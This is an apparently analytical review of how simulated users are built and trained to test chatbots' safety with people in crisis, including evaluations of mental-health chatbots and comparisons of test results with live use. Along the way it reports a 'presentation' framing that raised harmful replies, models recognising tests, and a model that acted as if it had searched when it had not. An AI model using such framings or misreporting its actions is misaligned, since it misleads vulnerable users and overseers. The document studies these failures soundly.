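In their tests of the companion app Replika, Juneja and Lomidze checked each message against the simulated user's profile before sending it. This check should catch the mistake if the simulated woman forgets she has a sister. Over several months, though, it could also block messages that reflect real changes in her life. If she finds a job and tells her sister everything, her messages ought to stop matching a profile that describes her as unemployed and secretive. A profile for a long simulation therefore needs to separate facts that can't change, such as her childhood,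 from habits that change slowly and moods that can change within an hour.

A tester can estimate drift by running the same simulated user with a chatbot that gives only neutral acknowledgements, and with no events between sessions. For example, willingness to seek help might rise from 30% to 60% over 40 sessions with the chatbot under test, and from 30% to 50% with the neutral one. At most 10 points of the 30-point rise would then be evidence that the tested chatbot did better than a neutral listener. The other 20 could be drift, or could realistically reflect that some people recover without much help. Only data from real people could show how many do.

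The tester can also compare the simulator with a fresh copy. At session 40, the tester gives the copy the woman's profile, her current state and a summary of what has happened to her, then has both answer the same message many times. If the fresh copy usually refuses help and the original usually accepts it, the accumulated text has probably changed how the model plays her, unless the summary left out something that would have changed her mind.

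## Training models to behave like users

An assistant model playing a user still behaves partly like an assistant, so some developers instead train a model on messages written by real users. This requires a large collection of real conversations, and such collections are scarcest for people in crisis.

The best evidence for training simulators comes from Suh and colleagues, who used simulated users to train small chatbots and had 283 people compare the chatbots. A chatbot trained with a prompted simulator did no better than the original, winning 51% of comparisons with it. A chatbot trained with a user model, which had learned from real users' messages, won 58% of comparisons with the original and 57% with the chatbot trained with the prompted simulator. Both simulators started from the same Qwen model, so the difference should come from the real messages. On a separate benchmark, enlarging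 the user model improved the chatbot trained with it, while enlarging the prompted simulator didn't. These were general-purpose conversations, and a simulator that is good for training chatbots may still be poor at estimating how often they fail.

### Learning from chat logs

Ordinary chat training teaches a model to predict the assistant's replies. For UserLM-8B, released in October 2025, Naous and colleagues reversed the roles:

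1. They took 343,951 English conversations with ChatGPT from WildChat for training. They kept each person's conversations together, so that nobody's messages appeared in both training and testing.
2. GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out the details.
3. A conversation of $K$ turns became $K+1$ examples, one for each user message and one in which the correct output was a marker ending the conversation.
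4. They trained a raw Llama model with eight billion parameters to give the real user's messages a high probability.

The last step minimises

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(u_t \mid z, h_t)$$

where $z$ is the summary, $h_t$ the conversation so far and $u_t$ what the person wrote next.

UserLM-8B had a perplexity of 7.4 on conversations from a different collection, while the best prompted Llama model had 20.8. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses among at each step, so lower is better. The AI detector Pangram gave UserLM-8B's opening messages an average 80% chance of being written by a human, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

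Two of the team's tests measure how often the simulated user resists the chatbot. In one, the chatbot says it can't answer the user's question and suggests another topic. UserLM-8B stuck to its question 95% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. In the other, the chatbot asks the user to supply the answer. UserLM-8B avoided supplying it 94% of the time and GPT-4o 39%. The team treats higher scores as better, but no real people took these tests. Some people accept a change of subject, so 95% may be too high.

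GPT-4o, acting as the assistant, solved 74.6% of maths and programming problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. However, UserLM-8B conveyed only about 76% of the information in its task, compared with roughly 85% for the prompted simulators, and it often added demands of its own. Without results from real people attempting the same problems, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from realism and how much from these errors.

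### Why UserLM-8B scored 62.0

UserLM-8B seems humanlike on its developers' measures, but Zhou and colleagues gave it 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, about the same as GPT-3.5-turbo and nine points below GPT-4o. The two evaluations had different requirements. UserLM-8B learned from summaries that deliberately omit details, but a customer in τ-bench has to give specific flights, items and addresses. Its training examples were also limited to 2,048 tokens, which a detailed brief and a long service conversation can exceed.

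The measures also differ in scope. Pangram's score of 80% covers only opening messages, while the index covers whole conversations, survey answers and the agent's success rate. UserLM-8B's training did not prepare it to fill in a survey, and if it omits part of its order, the agent will fail for a reason unrelated to human behaviour.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* that detailed tasks are the problem. They tested simulators on 2,000 tasks with one to seven requirements each. They counted a conversation as valid if the simulated user conveyed at least 80% of the requirements, ended the conversation, avoided basic faults such as copying its brief, and got past at least one of three AI detectors. UserLM-8B's conversations were valid 50% of the time with one requirement, 10% with three, and about 1% or less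 with six or seven.

The low index score isn't evidence against trained user models in general. Phan and colleagues used a shorter version of the index that omits the survey, and the trained model Osim-8B scored 80.4 on it, compared with 76.7 for GPT-5.5.

### Staying on task

To fix this weakness, Gul and colleagues built UserLM-2.0, released in October 2026. They first trained a Llama model on WildChat conversations in much the same way as UserLM-8B. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model holds whole conversations of up to five turns and training favours those with higher rewards. The reward is

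$$r = q\,(c + n + e)$$

where $q$ is 1 if the conversation passes basic quality checks and 0 if it doesn't, and $c$ is the share of requirements conveyed. The term $n$ is 1 if a discriminator, a model trained to tell real users from simulated ones, judges the user's messages more likely real than not. Ending the conversation after conveying everything makes $e$ 0.2, ending it too early makes it −0.2, and never ending it makes it 0. A simulated user who conveys four of five requirements, fools the discriminator and then leaves gets 0.8 + 1 − 0.2, or 1.6.

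The team retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. When they left it fixed, the simulator settled on a narrow range of message lengths that fooled it, and only 11% of the resulting conversations got past any of the detectors used in the final evaluation.

| User | Requirements conveyed | Passed at least one detector | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
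| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real people | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

Fooling one detector out of three is a lenient standard. A discriminator trained on UserLM-2.0 gave the model's conversations an average 9% chance of being real. The version before reinforcement learning averaged 25% with its own discriminator. Reinforcement learning made the model much better at its task but apparently easier for a specialised detector to recognise.

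Of the simulators compared, UserLM-2.0 came closest to the pace at which real users reveal information. Real users conveyed 56% of their requirements in the first message, while two prompted models conveyed 70% to 77%.

This reward would be a bad fit for a crisis test because it favours conveying everything in the brief and penalises leaving with something unsaid. If the brief for the woman with the landlord listed her thoughts of suicide as a requirement, training would push the simulated user to mention them. For the 96% figure for real people, a language model had extracted the requirements from their own conversations, so the list left out anything they kept to themselves. The figure therefore doesn't show that people tell chatbots nearly everything.

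### Rewards for being difficult

Other developers reward the simulator for challenging the chatbot. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) were concerned that simulated customers give in too easily to a manipulative sales agent. Before each reply, their simulator writes out the agent's apparent goal, the priorities of the character it plays and what to do next. It also updates the character's trust, emotion, patience and participation.

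The model first learned from generated conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for staying in character, reasoning carefully, acting on its reasoning, and spotting and countering traps. The team tested it on 220 examples in which the agent used tricks such as false urgency. GPT-4o scored the larger version of the model at 74.5 for strategy, compared with 59.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best general model.

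Human raters comparing single replies to manipulation preferred UserLM-R1 to DeepSeek-R1 by 168 to 42. On whole ordinary conversations, they slightly preferred DeepSeek-R1, by 48 to 44, although the paper describes UserLM-R1 as consistently better. Skill at resisting manipulation is also a doubtful measure of realism. Real people fall for false urgency, which is why salespeople use it, and someone in despair is unlikely to answer a chatbot with a logical counterargument.

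MIMESIS, which Phan and colleagues released in October 2026, covers more kinds of difficult behaviour. Its first training stage resembles UserLM-8B's but is much larger, with 21.2 million examples from 62 collections. The second stage uses 2,155 conversations from ThoughtTrace, one of the few sources that record what users left unsaid. ThoughtTrace participants reported why they had sent their messages and what they thought of the replies, and the model learned to write such a thought privately before each message.

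GPT-5.6 then searched the ThoughtTrace conversations for uncooperative behaviour and sorted it into 13 patterns. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others included refusing to answer a clarifying question, repeating a request after learning it was impossible, and dropping a subject before resolving it.

In the last stage, the simulator practised these patterns as a customer in support conversations, alongside 23 other simulation tasks. Its reward for each conversation was

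$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

where $e$ measures whether the assigned behaviour appeared, $p$ whether it came at a suitable point, $n$ whether it seemed natural and $c$ whether it fitted the facts. If the simulator announced the behaviour ("as a frustrated customer, I will now...") instead of acting it out, the reward was halved. A third of the conversations had no assigned behaviour, and in such conversations the finished model remained cooperative.

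Training MIMESIS on the 13 patterns raised its score on the shortened User-Sim Index from 73.9 to 80.2, just below Osim-8B's. In another test, a judge could still tell its conversations from real ones about 89% of the time, compared with 92% for Claude Opus 5's.

MIMESIS also came closest to reproducing the agent's success rates with real customers, but the human figure may come from tests of an older agent. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real customers and in 82% to 84% with leading models prompted to act as customers. Zhou and colleagues had obtained the same 63.6% with real customers and GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that result, some of the gap reflects a better agent, and a simulator that lowers GPT-5.5's success rate to 63.6% would be harder to serve than real customers are.

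Training with this reward teaches the model to be difficult on request, but not how often people are difficult. The model can also exaggerate the behavior, as it did when playing the shop customer who never gave a name and postcode.

### Learning from a detector in mental health conversations

*Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what a safety tester needs. The researchers trained a simulator on conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, and checked whether the simulator could predict how often different versions of the chatbot fail with real users.

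1. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict users' messages in up to 160,000 real sessions. It also received the person's profile, summaries of earlier sessions, recent messages and a summary of the session it was about to simulate.
2. The simulator produced new sessions, and a smaller Llama model learned to tell them from real ones. After each user message $t$, this discriminator gave a probability $p_t$ that the session was real.
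3. Each simulated message received a reward for how much it changed the discriminator's mind:

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

4. At the points with the highest and lowest rewards, the simulator wrote eight alternative messages. The team paired a message that made the session look more real with one that made it look less real.
5. They trained the simulator to favour the better message in each pair, using a method called direct preference optimisation.
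6. They trained a new discriminator on the improved simulator's sessions and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

Suppose the woman with the landlord thanks the chatbot warmly for the fifth time, and the discriminator's estimate of the probability that she is real falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The reward is −1.25. If she had typed "ok" and the estimate had risen to 0.7, the reward would have been +0.44, so the simulator would learn to prefer "ok" there. The discriminator needs the earlier messages as input because a single thank-you is believable on its own.

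Training on real sessions had already made the simulated users less agreeable. About 15% of real users' messages contained "change talk", such as committing to a specific healthy action. The rate was about 40% for the prompted models, while the trained simulators came close to the real rate. The woman's promise to call her sister is an example of change talk, though the figures cover Ash's users in general, not people in crisis specifically.

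### What the correlation of 0.818 covers

GPT-5 read each session and flagged chatbot messages that contained any of more than 35 kinds of failure, such as dismissive wording, repetitive questions or bad advice. It flagged 3.0% of chatbot messages in real sessions, 3.1% to 3.3% in sessions with the trained simulators and 1.0% to 2.5% in sessions with prompted ones.

The team then compared failure rates across 14 configurations of the chatbot, built on Qwen, Llama and GPT models. In the table, a correlation of 1 means simulated and real failure rates rise and fall together perfectly. The last column shows how much the simulated mix of problems differs from the real one, where 0 means no difference.

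| Simulator | Correlation with real failure rates | Difference in mix of problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.484 | 1.566 |
| Kimi K2, prompted | 0.564 | 0.453 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 0.629 | 0.542 |
| Trained on real sessions only | 0.528 | 0.671 |
| After one round with a discriminator | 0.685 | 0.630 |
| After two rounds | 0.818 | 0.318 |
| After three rounds | 0.781 | 0.148 |

A simulator trained only on real sessions produced about the right average failure rate, but it was no better than prompted Llama at showing which configurations were worse. The ability to identify worse configurations seems to have come from the discriminator.

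The best correlation, 0.818, is encouraging but imprecise. With only 14 configurations, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.94, and the figure is the highest of several the team calculated on the same 14. All the configurations are versions of one company's chatbot, so the result doesn't show that the simulator could rank unrelated products.

Most of the failures don't involve a crisis either. The list includes failing to offer crisis resources when someone mentions suicide, but Zhu and colleagues give no separate correlation for it. The overall correlation could be just as high even if the simulator were useless for predicting how a chatbot handles suicide.

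Some problems count only if the user reacts. Going in circles counts only when the user shows frustration, and an invented fact about the user counts only when they object. A polite simulated user therefore lowers the measured failure rate even if the chatbot's messages are just as bad. This may be one reason the prompted simulators found so few problems.

The team also checked the simulator against a real experiment, in which Slingshot had retrained three models to reduce problems. The simulation predicted that all three would get worse. With real users, the problem rate rose from 2.71% to 3.56% for the Qwen-based model and from 2.32% to 2.64% for the Llama-based one, but fell from 1.54% to 1.42% for the GPT-based one. Only the first change was statistically significant. The paper says that the simulated and real changes went in the same direction for all three models, which is wrong for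 the GPT-based one. The check used the simulator from before the rounds with a discriminator, so it did not test the best version.

Long conversations remain a weakness. For two versions of the simulator, a discriminator was barely better than guessing after one message but identified 87% to 90% of sessions correctly by the 25th turn. A longer session gives the discriminator more evidence, so later messages aren't necessarily less realistic. But testers can't assume that a simulated user still looks real at the end of a long conversation.

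Six of the seven authors work for Slingshot, which can't share the sessions for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the same data. The simulator also relies on a summary of a real session, so the study doesn't show how well it would play an invented person.

### How persistent should a simulated user be?

A simulated user who refuses every suggestion of help is as unrealistic as one who accepts the first. In SAFE-Teen, chatbots failed more often when users pushed back, so an unrealistic amount of pushback would distort a chatbot's results.

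The choice of training method affects how often a simulator refuses. Suppose 30% of real people refuse a helpline at a certain point in a conversation, and let $q$ be the simulator's chance of refusing there. If the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for accepting, the average reward is $q$, and training pushes $q$ towards 1. A model that learns to predict real messages instead maximises

$$0.3\log q + 0.7\log(1-q)$$

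which is highest at $q = 0.3$, the real rate. An ideal discriminator also pulls towards 0.3. If the simulator always refuses, each refusal makes it look less real, and if it refuses only 10% of the time, each refusal makes it look more real. Real training only approximates this, but it is a good reason to learn persistence from records instead of rewarding it directly.

A simulator needs to match how users respond to repeated suggestions as well as how often they refuse the first one. For example, two simulators might both have 60 of 100 users refuse when the chatbot first suggests a helpline. In one, those 60 never change their minds. In the other, a fifth of those still refusing accept each further suggestion, so about 20 are left after five more. Repeating the suggestion would look pointless with the first simulator and effective with the second. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots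 differ greatly in whether they repeat such advice, so the choice of simulator could determine which chatbot looks better. A realistic user would also respond to how the chatbot makes the suggestion, and might refuse a curt referral but consider one that came after careful listening.

Some simulators for support conversations can resist. Heo and colleagues' model resists as strongly as the tester chooses, and Zhu and colleagues' simulator learns resistance from real users of a mental health chatbot. Zhu and colleagues report disagreement with the chatbot in general, but not separately for when it suggests a helpline or a therapist. Their simulated users also ran into contradictions and confusing wording more often than real users did. The team thinks this happened because the simulated users kept engaging with a chatbot that was behaving badly, so they may persist too much.

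### Whether the training data include people in danger

Zhu and colleagues say that expressions of crisis and resistance to engaging with the chatbot are both rare in their sessions, but they don't say how many there are. Rare messages contribute little to a simulator's training, so it can match the average user well even if its training data includes very few suicidal people.

The other models were trained on conversations less like those of the people a crisis test simulates. UserLM-8B learned from general ChatGPT conversations that were not selected for danger or distress. UserLM-2.0 used only the part of WildChat labelled non-toxic, and such a filter may remove messages about violence or self-harm as well as insults. UserLM-R1 learned from generated business conversations, and MIMESIS practised its 13 difficult behaviours on customer support. *SimAI* does play patients, but it also learned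 from simulated conversations.

Starting from a raw language model may still help a simulator play users in danger. UserLM-8B has probably had none of the usual safety training, so it should be less likely to refuse such roles or soften them, though Naous and colleagues didn't test this. They warn that it may also be more likely to produce toxic language.

Training on more crisis data would create a privacy risk. Gul and colleagues warn that a model trained directly on users' messages can repeat private information from them. The risk is greatest for rare and distinctive messages, including many disclosures of suicidal thoughts. Zhu and colleagues automatically removed names, phone numbers and other identifiers, but that doesn't always make a person anonymous, as with case reports.

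## Whether simulated tests overstate or understate real risk

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined whether tests exaggerate a chatbot's faults by comparing its test results with its record among real users. They studied Ash, the mental health chatbot whose sessions Zhu and colleagues used to train their simulator. They repeated four published safety tests on Ash, then searched 20,000 real conversations for people at risk of suicide or self-harm whom it hadn't directed to help. They report that Ash failed far more often in the tests than in real use.

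### Four tests of Ash

Ash's results depended heavily on the test. In one, a judge recorded whether the chatbot directly answered 30 questions about suicide. Ash did so in 11.3% of runs and GPT-5 in 54.4%. The paper's abstract counts these answers as enabling or harmful content, but some of the questions are harmless, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year or where to find help online. On the six questions that clinicians considered riskiest, GPT-5 never answered directly and Ash did so in 0.17% of runs, so Ash's lower overall rate comes entirely from the other 24 questions.

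Another test used ten prompts about suicide and self-harm. Ash's replies were harmful 0.4% of the time at first and 10.0% of the time after the tester added "This is for a presentation." In the remaining tests, Ash gave safe replies at least 99.8% of the time, both to blunt requests for dangerous help and to scripted attempts to get around its safeguards.

None of the four tests used a simulated user who could react to the chatbot. Three consist of one or two prompts, and the fourth follows a script of 9 or 11 turns. So a difference between their results and real use can't show whether simulated users are too easy or too hard on a chatbot.

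### What the audit counted

The chatbot Ash can suggest a crisis line, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if it finds signs of risk. To look for users whom both had missed, Stamatis and colleagues used a language model to judge each conversation four times. Two clinical psychologists then read the conversations that this model had flagged and the classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements.

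| Conversations | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Found by clinicians to involve risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Without crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three missed cases concerned self-harm, not suicide. In one, the user's final message was only the letters "SH". In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but gave no number. In the third, Ash talked the user out of an urge to self-harm without listing any resources, and the user later left grateful feedback. The team calls these edge cases, which seems fair.

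The failure rate depends on the denominator. Three in 20,000 is 0.015%, and three in the 800 flagged conversations is 0.38%, the team's main figure. But clinicians found no risk in 264 of those 800, so a better denominator would be the number of people actually at risk. Nobody reports how many of the 456 conversations caught by the classifier were genuine, so Ash's miss rate could be anywhere from 0.56% (3 of 536, if all were) to 3.75% (3 of 80, if none were).

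These figures also leave out anyone whose risk the judge overlooked, and the team describes its estimate as a lower bound. In September a conversation counted if the judge flagged it in at least one of four readings, while in December it needed three flags. The stricter rule probably excluded conversations with only faint hints of risk, so the lack of missed cases in December doesn't show that Ash had improved. Reading a random sample of all conversations would reveal overlooked cases, but only if the sample was large. If 1% of conversations involve real risk, a random sample of 600 would contain about six of them. Even if the chatbot handled all six properly, its miss rate could still be as high as 39%.

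The tests also scored whether a reply was direct or harmful, while the audit scored whether the person received crisis resources. A chatbot that showed the banner and then gave harmful advice would pass the audit. The tests used Ash's language model without the classifier, whereas the audit covered the whole product. The lower failure rate in real use could come from the classifier, the scoring or the users, and the study can't separate their effects.

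Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The audit covers only people who chose a mental health app and agreed to share their data, so its results are weak evidence about general chatbots or companion apps.

Still, real conversations contain things that few test writers would invent. One user made up a code in which shapes stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours for how close the user was to acting. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but Ash interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources.

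### From a test result to a population

A developer who wants to know how often a chatbot will fail in use has to combine the test results with information about the users. If users of type $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of the population and the chatbot fails them with probability $f_k$, the overall failure rate is

$$R = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

The test supplies $f_k$, but $w_k$ has to come from real use. OpenAI has published one such share, estimating that 0.15% of active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (*OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

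The 0.15% in the table is OpenAI's estimate, and the other figures are invented. The failure rate is the chance that the chatbot fails a user of that type in a given week.

| Type of user | Share of test | Share of real users | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly suicidal | 60% | 0.15% | 5% |
| Suicidal but only hinting | 0% | 0.30% | 40% |
| Not suicidal | 40% | 99.55% | 0% |

The test's overall failure rate is 60% of 5%, or 3%. The real rate is 0.15% of 5% plus 0.3% of 40%, or about 0.13%. The test overstates the overall rate more than twentyfold because so many of its users are suicidal.

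A careful tester would correct for this by weighting openly suicidal users by their real share of all users. The estimated failure rate would then be 0.0075%, which is 17 times too low because the test included no users who only hinted at being suicidal. Among 800 million people, that rate implies 60,000 failures a week, but the real number is about a million.

The same test overstates the risk to the average user and understates the risk to suicidal users. In this example, the chatbot fails 5% of the suicidal users in the test but 28% of all suicidal users, because most of them only hint that they are suicidal.

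OpenAI's estimate can't provide the missing share, because it counts explicit signs. Someone who typed only that the rent won't matter after this month probably wouldn't be counted. The estimate is also a share of weekly users, so a tester can't apply it directly to a failure rate per conversation or per reply. People in crisis may have many more conversations in a week than other people.

### Biases in both directions

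Reweighting corrects the mix of users but not the behaviour of each simulated user. The table lists the main ways that behaviour, or the design of the test, can distort a failure rate.

| Feature of the test | Effect on the chatbot's apparent safety | Evidence for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Users give in easily | Looks safer | Measured with simulated teenagers |
| Users disclose danger early | Looks safer | Inferred |
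| The model softens the danger | Looks safer | Inferred |
| Conversations are short | Looks safer | Measured in replays of real delusional conversations |
| Users press for a failure | Looks less safe | Measured by rewriting simulated users' messages |
| The test stops at the first failure | Looks less safe if scored by reply | Follows from the arithmetic |
| Users never leave | Usually looks less safe | Mostly inferred |

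Even where an effect has been measured, the size of the bias is unknown. In SAFE-Teen, pushing back raised the rate at which chatbots diagnosed a mental health condition by 11.8 percentage points, but nobody has counted how often real teenagers push back. If half of them do but only a tenth of simulated teenagers do, a test would understate the failure rate by about 4.7 points (0.4 × 11.8), whereas there would be no bias if both groups pushed back equally often.

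The evidence is weaker for early disclosure. Researchers have documented that simulated users do this, but not how much it changes a chatbot's failure rate in a crisis. They don't seem to have measured softening or its effect.

Stopping at the first failure had only a small effect on SIM-VAIL's scores for whole conversations.

Simulated users who never end the conversation produce some odd transcripts. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes one who finally agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting with GPT-5 from an ambulance and from the hospital. GPT-5 responded positively and didn't question the story. A real person would probably have stopped chatting, and every extra turn gives the chatbot another chance to fail.

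Long tests can also understate risk, because extra turns give the model more chances to help. In ChatGPT's web interface, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often over 20 turns. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at turn four and then declined, while GPT-5's were infrequent at first and peaked near the end. A user who left after five turns would therefore have received more suggestions from GPT-4o, the model that did worse in the study overall, but a test in which every user stays for 20 turns would not show this difference.

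Some models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The ordinary tests were coding tasks, exam questions and tests of deception or cheating, with obvious clues such as a request for a file named "solution". Simulated users in crisis may be harder to recognise, although long, tidy messages could reveal that they are simulated.

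### The model under test and the product people use

Most automated tests reach the chatbot through an API, which lets software send messages to a model. The public uses a website or an app, where the company may add its own instructions, filters or a program that passes sensitive messages to another model. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether chatbots behave differently through the two routes. Kimi K2 played the user in 14 scenarios about conspiracies, mania and strange theories, with most of the set-up taken from *Spiral-Bench*. Each scenario ran once by each route with GPT-4o and with GPT-5, which produced 56 conversations of 20 turns.

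For the web conversations, research assistants copied every message into ChatGPT by hand. They also graded each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as reinforcing a delusion.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. But GPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website. So testers can't assume that a model is always safer on the website than through the API, or apply the same correction to every API result.

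GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o through both interfaces, but its lead was larger through the API. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5. Through the API, the ratio must have been roughly six or more, since GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour there as on the website and GPT-5 showed slightly less.

Each combination had only 14 conversations, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The two assistants' grades for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, though the main results held whichever grader the team used. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't calibrate their simulated user against real conversations, and that they tested ChatGPT without its memory of earlier chats.

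Kirgis and colleagues also compared GPT-5's behaviour over time. In August 2025, it showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in the same 14 scenarios through the API. In October, the model with the same name showed far more good behaviour than bad. The August results were still useful for finding faults in that version, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that efforts to benchmark safety are "practically for naught" if a model can change this much without a new name.

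A model update probably explains much of the reversal. The tests used gpt-5-chat-latest, a name that doesn't refer to a fixed version. OpenAI reported that the August version of GPT-5 scored 27.3% on a test of hard mental health conversations, and the 3 October version scored 92.6%. Published failure rates should therefore include a date as well as a model name.

Newer models also behave differently across interfaces. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compared seven of them on psychological questionnaires, and the versions reached through the API scored lower for hostility than those in the chat interface. The paper notes that one might have expected the chat versions to be more restrained. But questionnaire answers may not predict how a chatbot treats someone in distress.

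Anthropic's safety documents contain similar evidence that instructions affect how safely a model behaves. Claude Fable 5 handled discussions of suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models in some respects, and Anthropic says that changing the instructions on its website largely dealt with this. Anthropic later reported that the website's safety instructions also improved Claude Mythos 5.1's handling of harm. Testing either model without these instructions would overstate the risks for people using the website, but might be accurate for people using another company's app that runs the same model without such instructions.

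### Hard tests and live traffic

OpenAI says it added simulated users to its mental health tests ahead of GPT-5.3 Instant. Its later safety documents report the results as the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with policy. It is hard to work out the risk per person from that share. If 96% of messages comply and every conversation has 20 replies, the failures could all be in 4% of conversations or be spread over as many as 80%.

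The blogger thezvi makes a more basic objection in *GPT 5.5*, that these tests check for policy violations rather than whether a reply helps or harms the user. A chatbot could follow the policy in every message and still leave a desperate person feeling dismissed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how much failure rates on a hard test can differ from those in ordinary use. On difficult prompts about harassment, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's replies broke the rules. OpenAI also had the model answer a broadly representative sample of real conversations and estimated that 0.056% of its replies would break the harassment policy, a rate about 300 times lower. OpenAI warns that its estimates from real conversations can be significantly biased, but bias is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

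Anthropic's multi-turn tests also concentrate on difficult cases. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. The remaining 14% is the failure rate in those scenarios and doesn't measure how often Claude fails suicidal people who use it. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says it updated the tests to keep up with new threats and adversarial behaviour. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses but not for estimating ordinary risk.

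A hard test can still be useful if it shows whether a new model is better or worse than the last. OpenAI compared hard tests with live measurements when it released GPT-5.1. The hard tests were mostly very long conversations that already contained bad replies from older models. The live measurements came from experiments in which some users received the new model.

| GPT-5.1 compared with the previous version | Hard tests | Live measurements |
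|---|---|---|
| Instant model, mental health | Worse (94.4% to 88.3%) | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Thinking model, mental health | Better (46.6% to 68.4%) | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant model, emotional reliance | Worse (98.6% to 94.5%) | Worse, low confidence |
| Thinking model, emotional reliance | Worse (81.2% to 78.5%) | Better, high confidence |

The hard test and the live experiments disagree in two of the four rows. Only the last live result in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) has high statistical confidence, and it contradicts the hard test. The other disagreement may be noise, because the live experiments were small and bad replies were very rare.

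These hard tests had no simulated users. OpenAI published the closest comparison for simulated users, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model did worse on self-harm in simulation but showed no increase in undesirable responses in live experiments.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI studied the question more systematically. They took real conversations with an earlier model, replayed them to each new model, and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

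For the kinds of banned content that both methods covered, the replays correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common after release 92% of the time, counting only changes of at least 1.5 times. OpenAI's hard prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. Hard prompts may have done poorly because developers build them from the previous model's failures, so they miss new weaknesses and overstate old ones.

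The replays predicted exact rates less well. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five, but for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming the rates hadn't changed since the previous model. The worst forecast was 21 times too low, but it was for a behavior unrelated to vulnerable users, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched.

Williams and colleagues also tried simulating more than one turn and saw no meaningful improvement. Their aim was to forecast problems across ordinary traffic, so this result doesn't show that simulated users are useless. Delusional spirals over hundreds of turns are rare, and a method could miss them completely while getting the common problems right. The team similarly notes that a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. It suggests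 oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the extra weight, as in the formula above.

### Whether rankings survive

A company choosing between two models may not need accurate failure rates if the test ranks the models correctly. An error that affects every chatbot equally doesn't change the ranking, but leaving out a type of user can reverse it. In the invented example, chatbot A fails 5% of openly suicidal users and 40% of those who only hint. Suppose chatbot B fails 10% and 20% of these groups. A would do better in a test with only openly suicidal users, but its overall failure rate in use is 0.13%, compared with 0.075% for B.

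*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), another OpenAI study, provides the strongest evidence that models rank similarly under different testing methods. Sheahan and Carroll replayed WildChat conversations to models from several companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. They compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in synthetic multi-turn conversations. Both methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs among 11 models in the same order.

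The two rankings agree remarkably well, given that one comes from short, ordinary chats and the other from elaborate artificial ones. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. They also suggest that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as making things up, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare, serious failures. Neither ranking used live traffic or measured harm to vulnerable people, and about two thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages.

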